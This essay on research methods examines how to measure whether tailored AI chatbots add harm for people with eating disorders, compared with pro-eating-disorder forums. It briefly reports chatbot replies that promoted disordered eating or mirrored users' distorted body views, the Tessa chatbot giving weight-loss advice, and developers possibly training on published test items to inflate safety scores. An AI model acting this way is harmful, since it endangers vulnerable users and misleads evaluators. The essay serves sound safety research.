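### Developers' own tests

AI companies have begun to publish separate scores for eating disorders. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on an August update to ChatGPT, uses difficult conversations based on real use to test whether replies meet the company's rules for users under 18. On the eating disorder test, where 1 is a perfect score, the previous model scored 0.635 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.808. Both models scored lower on eating disorders than on any of the other five categories.

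The improvement of 17 percentage points looks large, but OpenAI also wrote that it had observed no statistically significant differences from the older models. If this applies to the eating disorder score, the test probably contained no more than about 50 conversations, because a difference that size would normally be significant in a larger test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published four weeks later, reports further progress in all six categories, with eating disorders among the two that improved most.

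Anthropic began testing disordered eating separately from suicide and self-harm in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 8*, a summary of the card's appendix. The two topics need separate scores because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm in the same set of tests for under-18s, so averaging the two scores would have made its eating disorder replies look much better than they were.

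These tests show whether a company's models are improving by its own standards. OpenAI writes both the rules and the test, and it warns that the scores do not estimate how often bad replies occur in everyday use. The tests also do not include human replies, so even a perfect score would not show how much safer the chatbot was than a forum.

### The nearest comparison with human replies

In *Generative AI for eating disorders*, Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) came closest to comparing chatbot replies with community posts. They collected 3,634 posts from eating disorder communities on Reddit and the 22,359 replies members had written. They then had GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral reply to the same posts, with instructions to write as a peer offering support.

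The AI replies were generally longer and more polite than the human ones, but also more repetitive and less creative. Empathy scores varied between the models. The posts predate the Covid pandemic, so the human replies can't contain text copied from ChatGPT, which makes them a cleaner baseline than posts from 2026 would be.

Clinicians then examined 100 of the AI replies for possible harm. They found that every model gave some replies that promoted disordered eating or showed bias, such as favouring weight loss. Other replies ignored emotional cues or gave health advice that was too general. The clinicians did not examine human replies in the same way, so Yim and colleagues can say how the two kinds of reply differ in style, and that some AI replies are harmful, but not which kind is harmful more often.

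Even with that extra step, the comparison would have used the wrong community for measuring added harm. Members of a support community usually try to help one another recover, and moderators may remove dangerous posts, whereas members of a pro-ana forum may encourage the illness. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of a chatbot's replies are high-risk, compared with 10% in a support community and 50% on a pro-ana forum. Someone who leaves the support community for this chatbot would get high-risk advice more often, while Nora, who would leave a pro-ana forum, would get it less often.

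It can be hard to tell whether a forum promotes eating disorders or supports people who have them. The abstract of *Safer for Whom?* says its questions came from a pro-anorexia community, while the methods section describes a forum that supports people with eating disorders. Both descriptions may be fair, since many sites contain both kinds of post. The difference hardly matters for an audit of chatbots, because the researchers used only the questions. But it could reverse the result of a comparison with human replies, so researchers should grade a sample of a forum's posts before deciding what to call it.

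### Grading both answers blind

A study is still needed in which several clinicians grade answers from a pro-eating-disorder forum and a chatbot to the same questions, without knowing which answers came from which source.

Researchers could start with a random sample of questions posted before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some will have no community reply to compare with a chatbot's. Researchers should still report how many of these there are, because a chatbot would have answered them and any harm from its answers would be new.

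Most of the other questions will have several replies; the Reddit posts averaged about six. Picking the most popular or most shocking reply would bias the comparison, so the researchers should choose one at random. They could also grade whole threads as a second analysis, since a reader sees every reply, including any from members who object.

The chatbot should receive the same background that forum members had, such as the person's earlier posts. Otherwise, the study would be comparing tailored forum answers with general chatbot ones. Comparing the chatbot's reply with a second one written without that background would show how tailoring changes the text, but measuring how tailoring affects people would require a different kind of study.

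Length also affects the comparison, because a longer reply has more room for both harmful advice and warnings. The researchers could ask the chatbot to write about as many words as the human did. This makes the comparison fairer but less realistic, because a chatbot that has to be brief may drop its warnings. It would be sensible to grade a reply of normal length as well and report both results.

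At least three clinicians would then independently grade every reply in the seven categories. They should see the replies in random order, with the two items in each pair well apart. Before grading starts, the researchers need a rule for combining the grades. For example, a reply could count as high-risk if at least two clinicians give it a high rating in the same category.

### A worked example with 97 pairs

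Suppose the researchers use 97 questions and get the following results, which are invented.

| | Chatbot reply high-risk | Chatbot reply not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Forum reply high-risk | 10 | 25 |
| Forum reply not high-risk | 12 | 50 |

The forum gave a high-risk reply to 35 of the questions (36%) and the chatbot to 22 (23%). To find out whether chance could explain this gap, the researchers can use McNemar's test, which is designed for pairs. It ignores the 60 questions on which the forum and the chatbot got the same result, and looks only at the 37 on which they differed. If the two were equally risky, those 37 pairs should split roughly evenly, like coin tosses. The actual split was 25 to 12:

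χ² = (25 − 12)² ÷ (25 + 12) = 169 ÷ 37 ≈ 4.57

This corresponds to a p value of about 0.03. An exact binomial test gives 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The estimated difference is 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 25.

The result is fragile. If the clinicians changed their minds about one of the 25 forum replies, the exact p value would rise to 0.065. In the audit by Wang's team, Claude and the clinician disagreed on about a quarter of their ratings, so a change of one or two grades is plausible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this size, the researchers would need about 165 questions.

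The 12 questions on which only the chatbot gave a high-risk reply are worth reading closely. If most of those replies agreed with a user's distorted view of her body, for instance, the developer would have a specific fault to fix, even though the chatbot did better overall.

In the example, a smaller share of the chatbot's replies were high-risk, but its users could still come to more harm because they may get more replies. Suppose Nora gets two replies a week to her own questions on the forum and 30 from the chatbot. At the example's rates, she would get about 0.7 high-risk replies a week from the forum and nearly seven from the chatbot. She also reads other members' threads, which would raise the forum's total. The grades don't show which replies she would believe or act on, or how many people would switch from the forum to the chatbot.

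### Hiding which reply came from a machine

Clinicians who recognise a chatbot's reply are no longer grading blind. Some might mark it down because they distrust chatbots, and others might be reassured by its polite tone. Given the differences that Yim and colleagues found, many clinicians would probably recognise the chatbot quickly.

Researchers can try to hide whether a reply came from a chatbot or a community post by removing usernames, emojis, headings and bullet points, and correcting the spelling. They could also have an editor rewrite every reply in the same plain style and ask a second person to check that the meaning hasn't changed. Afterwards, they should ask the graders to guess the source of each reply. With 194 replies, a grader guessing at random would get about 97 right. More than 110 correct guesses would suggest that the grader could still tell the sources apart.

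Editing the replies to disguise their source may also hide part of the harm. A forum member's slang may show readers that the writer is ill too, which may make the advice more persuasive. A chatbot's fluent, confident tone can make poor advice sound authoritative. Cheri Levinson, one of the experts Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, said that people with eating disorders often think in black-and-white terms, which makes it harder for them to question such advice. To measure the effect of style, the researchers could give some graders the edited replies and others the originals. If one source's originals get much worse grades than its edited replies, its style may be adding to the harm, although graders' prejudice about the source could produce the same result.

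### Long conversations

Most of the audits graded a single reply, but people can talk to a chatbot for hours, so even a low failure rate adds up. If a hypothetical 2% of replies were high-risk and each reply were independent of the others, a conversation with 30 replies would have a 45% chance of containing at least one high-risk reply. In practice, each reply depends on the conversation so far and often agrees with what the user has already said, so failures are likely to cluster in certain conversations, perhaps those with the most persistent or most unwell users.

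Testing long conversations is difficult because someone has to write the user's side. Sheen and colleagues pasted in prepared messages, so their invented children could not react to what the chatbot wrote. Wang's team tried using another model to play the user, but it drifted from the original question. They could then no longer tell whether the profile or the drift had changed the replies. Wang's team warns that its single-reply results may make the models look safer than they are in use.

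OpenAI also tests its models with simulated users, whose messages depend on the model's replies, and measures the share of all replies that follow its rules. These tests cover mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, but have no separate score for eating disorders. Their results can differ from what happens in real use. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor on the simulated self-harm conversations, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users.

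The natural forum equivalent of a long chatbot conversation is a long thread or an online diary with several months of comments. Clinicians could grade matched stretches of each, such as everything the forum and the chatbot wrote to a person in one week. They would need to judge the overall direction of the messages as well as the single worst one, since either source may gradually encourage the illness more.

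### Generated images

No audit of the seven categories tested generated images, even though one category is thinspiration. Wang's team graded only text for that category. OpenAI tests how its models handle images that users upload and gives scores for self-harm, hate, extremism and erotic content, but not for eating disorders.

The experts were particularly worried about pictures. Patients often lower their goal weight as they lose weight, and an image generator could supply a new, thinner picture each time. Erin McAweeney, who studies online communities, imagined users editing photographs of an already thin pop star to look even thinner. Pictures of fat bodies can also be dangerous, because some people with a history of anorexia use them to frighten themselves into losing weight.

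Researchers could pair generated images with pictures from a thinspiration gallery and ask clinicians to grade them without knowing their source. The clinicians would need a description or photograph of an invented user beside each pair, because the most worrying feature of a generated image is that it may look like the user. Researchers should also record how many attempts each generated image took, because a generator that nearly always refuses may add little to what a gallery already offers.

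### When the model changes

A company can replace its chatbot's model overnight, so a comparison of the chatbot's replies with old forum posts can go out of date even if nobody edits or deletes the posts. OpenAI's published eating disorder scores barely changed across successive versions of GPT-5.5 Instant (0.637, 0.657 and 0.635), but the next model scored 0.808. A comparison finished in July 2026 could have been out of date by the second week of August.

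Changes can also make a chatbot worse. Winecoff and Klyman describe Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered to people with eating disorders. Tessa originally used a limited set of prewritten replies. According to the association, its technology supplier then switched Tessa to a generative model without telling the association, and in 2023 Tessa began giving weight-loss advice. An audit of the original version would not have shown how the new one would behave.

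Researchers should record the date, exact model version and settings for every reply, and save the full text. Open models have an advantage because other researchers can run the same version years later. For a commercial chatbot, the team could repeat the test after each major update with the same questions and grading rules. They should mix some old replies in with the new ones to tell whether the chatbot has changed or the clinicians have become stricter. They should also keep some questions private, because a developer could train its model on published ones and raise its score without making other replies safer.

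## Separating the tailoring effect from the other effects of a chatbot

If Nora got worse after swapping her forum for a chatbot, tailoring would be only one possible reason. The chatbot also answers at any hour, and nobody else reads what she writes to it. A trial comparing a chatbot with a forum could show which does more harm but not why, because the two differ in at least seven features.

| Feature | Chatbot | Forum post | How researchers could vary it |
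|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the person | Reflects her messages, profile or stored history | Usually addresses any reader | Turn off memory and profile |
| Conversation | She can question a reply and get another | The text stays the same | Show fixed text of similar length |
| Constant availability | Replies in seconds at any hour | Replies depend on who is awake | Delay replies or limit the hours |
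| Privacy | No other user sees the exchange | Other members can read it | Hold the same conversation in a shared space |
| Agreement with the user | Often mirrors her view | Some members may object | Instruct the model to agree or to disagree politely |
| Apparent authority | Fluent and confident | Often reads like a fellow patient's opinion | Attribute the same text to a chatbot or a forum member |
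| Absence of peers | No friends or rivals | Support and competition from members | Add another person to the conversation |

Agreement is especially hard to separate from tailoring. According to *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), language models align more closely with users emotionally when given personal information about them. A tailored chatbot might therefore harm Nora because its replies fit her life, or because it agrees with her too readily. If agreement is the cause, the developer might be able to fix the problem without removing the chatbot's memory.

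Testing every combination of seven features, each either present or absent, would take 2⁷ = 128 groups. Researchers can use fewer groups by testing only a chosen subset of the combinations, known as a fractional factorial design, but some joint effects then become impossible to tell apart. *Web-based smoking-cessation programs* reports a trial with this design that tested five parts of an online programme on 1,866 smokers. Six groups are enough to measure the effect of tailoring alone.

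### A design with six groups

In a factorial design, researchers vary two or more features independently and compare the combinations. Here, one feature is whether participants have a conversation or read a fixed text. The other is whether the content is generic, tailored or falsely tailored. Generic content uses no information about the participant. Tailored content uses her profile and history and is labeled as tailored to her. Falsely tailored content is generic but has the same label.

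The figures below are invented average scores for body dissatisfaction on a 100-point scale, where higher is worse.

| Content | Fixed text | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 50 | 53 |
| Falsely tailored | 51 | 55 |
| Tailored | 52 | 58 |

Each comparison answers a different question:

- With generic content, conversation scores 3 points higher than fixed text (53 − 50). This is the effect of being able to talk back.
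- In conversation, falsely tailored content scores 2 points higher than generic content (55 − 53). The replies are equally generic, so this is the effect of believing that they fit.
- Tailored conversation scores 3 points higher than falsely tailored conversation (58 − 55). Both groups believe the replies fit them, so this is the effect of real fit.
- Tailored conversation scores 5 points higher than generic conversation (58 − 53). This is the whole tailoring effect for a chatbot, including the effect of the belief.

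Tailoring adds 2 points in fixed text (52 − 50) and 5 in conversation. Statisticians call the extra 3 points an interaction. Because of it, the share of the 8-point difference between the tailored chatbot and the generic text that is due to tailoring depends on whether people are reading or conversing. A researcher who compared only those two conditions could mistakenly attribute all 8 points to tailoring. A developer considering switching off a chatbot's memory needs the 5-point figure for conversation.

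Even the generic conversation includes some tailoring. If Nora writes that she skipped lunch, the model can respond to that without a profile or memory. Comparing the two conversation groups therefore measures the effect of adding stored information, but not the effect of tailoring within a single conversation. Researchers could show the model only her latest message, but it would then lose track of the conversation, making the chatbot worse as well as less tailored.

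A 200-word page of fixed text is a poor match for a long conversation, because the conversation contains more material. One solution is to give the fixed-text group a transcript of somebody else's generic conversation.

Another way to isolate the effect of fit is to give each tailored text both to its intended reader and to a randomly chosen stranger. Because the two groups read the same texts, any difference between them must come from fit, and not from the tailored texts being longer, kinder or safer.

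Mismatched text can be less persuasive than generic text, as Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) found in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*. In two experiments, about 1,300 US adults each read six appeals for cancer charities and could donate some of a ten-cent bonus. Some appeals suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some suited a different kind of person. The mismatched appeals did not claim to fit the reader. In the first experiment, readers rated mismatched AI-written appeals 0.34 standard deviations less persuasive than generic ones, while well-matched appeals did no better than generic ones. Comparing only matched with mismatched appeals would have made tailoring look helpful, so a generic group is essential for telling whether good tailoring helps or bad tailoring hurts.

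### Checking that the tailoring happened

A finding that tailoring has no effect means little if the replies were hardly tailored. Researchers should save everything the model receives, because a memory feature can fail to retrieve the relevant notes. They also need to examine the replies, since a model can receive information without using it.

For *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that could tailor its replies to a user's heart rate and pupil size, measured by a virtual reality headset. Before the main experiment, four judges looked for signs of tailoring without knowing which version of the chatbot had written each reply. They found tailoring in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both the readings and an instruction to use them, compared with 38 when it had only the instruction and 7 when it had only the readings.

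For eating disorders, clinicians could read a reply alongside two user profiles and pick the one the reply was tailored to. If they were right only half the time, the tailoring would have failed or been too subtle for outsiders to notice.

Researchers can also ask participants whether the chatbot seemed to know them, but the answers measure whether participants believe the replies were tailored more than how well the replies fit them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked this in a four-week trial described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Participants noticed when a chatbot could use their earlier conversations, rating its memory at 83.6 on average on a 100-point scale, compared with 33.0 when it couldn't. But they also rated a warm, friendly chatbot as 13 points more personalised than a cold one, even when neither had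 any memory. Real personalisation can also go unnoticed. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), an experiment on how people and chatbots change each other's opinions, participants could not tell personalised chatbots from standard ones.

In the six-group design, the tailored and falsely tailored groups should give similar answers to this question. If the falsely tailored group has realized the claim is false, the comparison between the two groups will reflect both how well the replies fit the participants and whether participants believe the replies were tailored. Participants will probably believe a vague claim, such as that the chatbot has taken account of a questionnaire, for longer than a claim that it remembers last Tuesday.

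Finally, the groups should differ only in the tailoring. In *Tailored to you*, a five-day trial by Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave the model in one group summaries of each participant's earlier conversations. This group was already less inclined than the control group to take the chatbot's advice on the first day (d = −0.35), when there were no earlier conversations to summarise, so memory can't explain the difference. This group's model had instructions on how to personalise its replies from the start, and Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that these may have caused the difference. Researchers could avoid the problem by giving the generic model the same instructions and a neutral text about as long as a real profile. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* used neutral text as a control to check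 whether extra text alone made the model more agreeable.

### Tailored health messages

Health researchers were testing tailored leaflets and letters long before chatbots existed. *Does tailoring matter?* (2007) pooled 57 studies of printed material intended to change health behaviour, with 58,454 participants in total. The average correlation between tailoring and behaviour change was r = 0.074. For two groups of equal size, this converts to an effect size of

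d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²) = 0.148 ÷ 0.997 ≈ 0.15

With an effect of that size, the average person who got tailored material would do better than about 56% of the comparison group. Tailored web programmes have had similar results. Across 40 studies with about 20,000 participants, the pooled effect was 0.14 at the end of the programme and 0.16 at follow-up.

These averages reflect more than the effect of tailoring. The result for printed material depended partly on what the comparison group received, and some of the web studies did not assign people at random. A tailored web programme may also differ from its comparison in several other ways. Wangberg, Nilsen and colleagues (2011) noted in *Effect of Tailoring in an Internet-Based Intervention for Smoking Cessation* that few researchers had tried to isolate the tailoring, so they compared two versions of one programme, with and without tailored content.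 A trial that switches a chatbot's memory on for some users and off for others takes the same approach.

It also matters which part of a message researchers tailor. *Effectiveness of Message Frame-Tailoring in a Web-Based Smoking Cessation Program* reports a factorial trial in which researchers tailored the content of the advice, its framing, both or neither. Of the 76 people who stopped smoking, 53 were in the two groups with tailored content and 23 in the two without. Tailoring the framing made no significant difference. Of the five parts studied in *Web-based smoking-cessation programs*, a success story closely tailored to the reader and a more personal source for the messages had the most influence on whether people were not smoking six months later.

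The success stories are worrying for eating disorders because a story about someone just like Nora who lost weight might encourage her, as a story about someone just like the reader who quit smoking may encourage that reader. But the people in these trials were mostly trying to become healthier, and the trials did not test whether tailoring gives harmful advice the same extra influence.

### The effect of believing that a message fits

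Part of the benefit of tailoring may come from telling people that a message is tailored. Webb (2005) tested this in *Do Expectancies Influence Outcomes for Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages?* She randomly assigned 205 smokers to a standard booklet or to what she called placebo tailoring, a booklet that looked highly personal but gave untailored advice. Some smokers first got a letter that raised their expectations of the booklet.

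Readers of the personal-looking booklet rated it higher, thought about the material more thoroughly, were readier to quit and made more progress towards quitting than readers of the standard one. The letter improved the first three of these outcomes but had no reported main effect on progress. Expectations may therefore change people's opinions of a message more easily than their behaviour.

Researchers have found similar effects outside health advice. In *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, adults received painful heat on the forearm while a machine supposedly delivered a current to relieve it. Those told that the machine was personalised to their genetics and physiology reported more relief than those told that it worked for people in general. The effect was small in the main experiment (standardised effect 0.20, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.36).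 *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people enjoyed a computer game more when they expected its AI to adapt to them, even though the AI didn't adapt.

A larger experiment had less clear results. Valle, Queen and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Tailored Communications for Health Risk Assessment*, gave 1,945 adults a tailored report on their smoking, exercise, eating or weight. For some readers, the introduction described the report as specially tailored, and for others it described the report as standard. The description made no overall difference to how engaged people were or what they thought of the messages. The test may have been weak, because everyone clicked on a link to a "personalized report" before reading it.

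If users' belief that replies are tailored to them matters, a company that switched off memory but kept advertising a chatbot that "gets to know you" would remove only part of the tailoring effect.

### Personalised persuasion by AI

The largest experiments on personalised AI concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models instructed to change their minds. Some models received the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some also used details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). This was roughly a twentieth of the average conversation's effect, which was about 9 points.

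Conversation mattered far more than tailoring. People who talked to a model changed their opinions by 2.9 to 3.6 points more than people who read a 200-word message written by the same model, which made conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive. If this also holds for eating disorders, a chatbot could be more harmful than a web page even without tailoring, and turning off its memory would help little.

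But conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while reading 200 words takes about one minute. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, so some of the advantage of conversation may come from the amount of material. The model could also answer each person's objections as they came up, which is a kind of tailoring that the 0.43 points do not include.

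Smaller studies have produced conflicting results. In the second experiment by Caffier and colleagues, personalised appeals received 13.7% of the available bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals (0.12 standard deviations). Their first experiment found no such gain. Wei and colleagues report a much larger effect. When their chatbot secretly adapted to users' heart rate and pupil size, users rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with adaptation and 26% of those without.

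That experiment had only 24 participants. The adaptive chatbot had an extra instruction to choose a tone to suit the user's state, and it asked fewer questions, so a more assertive style could account for some of the effect. To test this, researchers could give the model the same instruction with another person's readings.

On average, AI-written text seems about as persuasive as human-written text. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies and found almost no difference between the two (g = 0.02, where g is a version of d adjusted for small samples). But the results varied widely, and only one of the 12 estimates involved personalisation, so the average is almost no evidence about a chatbot that has months of Nora's messages.

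### Chatbots with memory over days and weeks

The trial by Kirk and colleagues resembles nightly conversations with a chatbot more closely than a single session of persuasion about tax policy does. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to chatbots with or without memory of earlier conversations, and asked them to talk for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also varied how strongly the chatbot tried to form a relationship and whether the conversations were about personal matters or politics.

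Memory had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, or on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot. It did shift their view of the chatbot slightly away from a tool and towards a friend, by 3 points out of 100. About 1,800 people completed the trial, enough to detect fairly small average effects on health.

The chatbot's manner had more influence on attachment. Compared with colder versions, relationship-seeking versions raised people's sense of being understood by 10 points and their sadness at the end of conversations by 6, though neither kind changed their health. People who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, and finished with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations). A search for harmful features might therefore do better to start with warmth and subject matter than with memory.

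The DeepMind trial by Akbulut and colleagues had similar results. Its 992 participants asked a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot used summaries of earlier conversations, another's used a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand, and a control group's used neither. People in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more competent and useful. These changes were about as large in the control group as in the two personalised groups.

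Akbulut and colleagues attribute most of the changes to repeated exposure. That is the most likely explanation, but every participant used a chatbot, so there was no comparison with people who didn't. Answering the same questions five days in a row might also have changed people's answers, as Blackburn and Hogg suspected in their own experiment.

The groups differed on some outcomes. The rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster among those whose chatbot had memory, although they did not report being more open. After the trial, they were also less likely than the control group to think it acceptable to seek advice from chatbots. Most of these comparisons were exploratory, and with so many outcomes a few differences could easily arise by chance.

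The trial could also have missed real effects. Akbulut and colleagues planned it around an effect size of 0.30, twice the average for tailored print materials. In a simple comparison of two groups of 330 people, roughly the size of theirs, an effect of 0.15 would reach statistical significance only about half the time. Their null results make a medium-sized average effect unlikely, but don't rule out one as large as tailoring usually has on health behaviour.

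Tailoring might also take time to have an effect. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) describes an experiment with AI messages that encouraged physical activity, some of them tailored to the reader's personality. People rated individual tailored messages no differently from the others, but those who received more of them had a different overall impression of the system. This was an association, and it concerned opinions rather than behaviour. Still, asking people only to rate single messages would not have revealed it.

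### Would people with eating disorders respond differently?

The strongest reason to expect a larger effect is that the trials of chatbots with memory studied people in general. Kirk and colleagues note reports of serious harm to vulnerable users. Idealised images do more harm to people at risk of an eating disorder than to viewers on average, and the same could be true of tailoring. To use invented figures, if tailoring worsened symptoms by 0.4 standard deviations in 5% of users and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 0.02 standard deviations, which neither trial could have detected.

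Tailoring could also enable new kinds of comparison. On a forum, Nora can compare herself with other members, but she can dismiss some of those comparisons because the members are taller or older. A chatbot with memory could compare her with how she was a month ago. If she had asked it to track her progress, any return to normal eating might look like a failure.

Pictures could make this worse, as the experts Winecoff and Klyman interviewed feared. If Nora saw a photo of herself altered to look thinner, that body might seem more attainable to her than a model's, and so motivate her more. The photo might also look so wrong to her that it had no effect.

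A suitable experiment would cross whose body the picture shows with whether it has been altered. Some participants would see their own photograph, unaltered or made thinner, and others would see a stranger's, unaltered or made thinner by the same amount. The extra effect of seeing one's own altered body is then

(own altered − own unaltered) − (stranger altered − stranger unaltered)

The unaltered photographs are needed because simply looking at a picture of oneself can be upsetting. None of the chatbot trials described above included pictures of the participants, so the small effects in those trials are not evidence that altered images are harmless.

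The effect of tailoring may also be smaller here than in other fields, for two reasons. Much of what Nora reads on her forum already fits her fairly well, because people with the same illness wrote it, whereas a smoker may find half of a generic leaflet irrelevant, which leaves tailoring more to improve. Nora may also trust a tailored reply less if it seems intrusive.

Tailoring could protect people, since models give safer replies when users disclose an eating disorder. If a chatbot had Nora's illness stored in its memory and encouraged her to see a doctor, better tailoring might make that advice more persuasive, as it has made advice to stop smoking more effective. The same memory could do harm in a more compliant model, so the direction of the tailoring effect may differ between chatbots.

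The case for a protective effect rests on direct evidence about replies to eating disorder questions, but not about how those replies affect readers. Randomised trials support a small average effect, but they measured effects on political opinions, health behaviour and general wellbeing. The case for a larger effect rests mainly on experts' concerns and on findings about other kinds of content. None of the trials of personalised chatbots described here set out to recruit people with eating disorders or measured their symptoms. Until one does, an average effect of about 0.15 in either direction is a reasonable starting guess for general users, with a much wider range for people who are already ill.

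## Running randomised trials without causing the harm under study

The most direct test of added harm would be to recruit people with eating disorders, give half of them a tailored chatbot that encourages the illness, and see how many get worse. No ethics committee should approve this trial, because some participants could become dangerously ill and none could expect to benefit.

Consent wouldn't solve the problem, because the disorder itself might be part of some people's reason for agreeing. People with anorexia often don't want to be rid of it, so some might volunteer because they hoped the chatbot would help them stay ill.

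Researchers usually justify random assignment on the grounds that they don't know which group will do better. That justification doesn't apply to replies that clinicians have already graded as high-risk, where the open question is how much damage they do. A trial is easier to defend if the exposure is mild and unlikely to hurt participants, if one group gets extra protection and the other loses nothing, or if experts don't know which version of a chatbot is safer.

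### Three designs researchers could defend

In the first design, adults at low risk of an eating disorder have a short conversation with a chatbot that makes mildly appearance-focused remarks, like those they might read in a fashion magazine. A second group reads equally mild forum posts, and a third talks to a chatbot about something neutral. Researchers randomly assign participants to the groups, so they can compare the chatbot directly with the posts.

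To limit harm, the trial can cover only a few minutes of weak content in people who are unlikely to become ill. Some risk remains even then, since healthy women in Jett and colleagues' experiment ate less after viewing pro-eating-disorder sites. They spent ninety minutes on real sites, which is too strong an exposure to repeat.

The second design recruits people who already talk to a chatbot about food or their bodies. Everyone keeps the chatbot, and a randomly chosen half get added safeguards, such as a filter that replaces high-risk replies or an offer to connect the user with a clinician. Earlier studies have also given extra help at random to people who are ill. *Effects of Chatbot Components to Facilitate Mental Health Services Use* (Fitzsimmons-Craft, Rackoff and colleagues) tested parts of a chatbot that encourages people with eating disorders to seek treatment. *The Effectiveness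 of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) tested a supportive chatbot with prewritten replies on people aged 16 and over who were waiting for eating disorder treatment.

A safeguard trial measures how much harm the safeguards remove, which may be more or less than the harm the chatbot adds. In the invented case of Nora, the tailored chatbot raised her symptom score from 3.6 to 3.9, an added harm of 0.3. If safeguards brought her score down to 3.7, the measured difference would be only 0.2. If they also persuaded her to see a doctor and her score fell to 3.3, the difference would be 0.6, twice the added harm.

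In this design, members of the comparison arm keep using a chatbot that the researchers suspect is harming them. The researchers didn't cause this exposure, but they can't read someone's conversations and do nothing as she deteriorates. They have to monitor both groups and step in when someone is in danger. This makes participants in both groups safer than ordinary users and probably shrinks the difference between the two groups.

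The third design randomly assigns participants to have a chatbot's memory on or off. The uncertainty here is real, since memory could make replies either safer or more harmful. Switching memory off for people who already have it on is easier to defend than switching it on for people who chose to do without it. The trial estimates the effect of tailoring replies to stored information, but it can't show whether the chatbot is worse than a forum.

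| Design | What it estimates | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, mild exposure in low-risk adults | Immediate effect of chatbot replies compared with posts | Vulnerable people, strong content, slow harm |
| Added safeguards for existing users | Harm that the safeguards remove | Harm they miss; any benefit they add inflates the figure |
| Memory on or off | Tailoring effect of stored information | Comparison with having no chatbot; tailoring within a conversation |

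### The internet, or the internet plus a chatbot

To estimate the harm a chatbot adds, researchers need to compare a group given community content and a chatbot with a group given community content only. The best model for this comparison comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet only and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models of the time.

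An eating disorder trial could take the same form by asking existing chatbot users to take a break. All participants would keep their usual internet access, but half would agree to go without chatbots for a month. If Nora went back to her forum during the break, that would be part of the effect being measured. Losing a chatbot can also hurt someone who depends on it for company, so researchers would need to monitor this group as closely as the other.

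The choice of comparison arm depends on the question. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) is a useful precedent for an arm without AI. The researchers randomly assigned people to the companion chatbot Replika or to an activity without AI for three weeks, and checked every day that they had done it. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, used three groups: a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT, and questionnaires alone. Using three groups let them separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of talking to any chatbot. Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, recommend a similar control, a chatbot that gives advice on something other than eating disorders.

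*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends showing both groups the same interface, with the AI features disabled for the comparison group. That is right for a trial of memory, where a different screen could affect people by itself. It makes less sense when comparing a chatbot with a forum, because the private chat window may contribute to the harm.

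### AI summaries, secret use and model updates

A comparison group with only internet access may still get AI-written answers, because search engines now put AI summaries above their results. Hong and colleagues blocked these summaries and every known chatbot on the laptops and phones they supplied, which they could do because participants worked in a laboratory for four hours a day. Participants in a home-based trial could still use AI on their own phones.

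Researchers who want to know what a chatbot adds to today's internet should let both groups keep the AI summaries. Blocking the summaries for the comparison group would bring the trial closer to measuring the effect of AI as a whole, but the baseline would be an internet that hardly anyone still uses.

Secret chatbot use in the comparison group is harder to deal with. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, that participants can turn to commercial chatbots after hours. In the biology trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Researchers running an eating disorder trial should expect more secret use and fewer admissions, since many people with these illnesses are used to hiding what they do.

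The guidelines recommend tracking use objectively, for instance with activity logs, and defining in advance what counts as following the assignment. The main analysis should be by intention to treat, which means comparing people by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they followed the assignment. Excluding those who didn't follow it would be a mistake, because people who go back to a chatbot may be the most unwell, and without them the two groups would no longer be alike.

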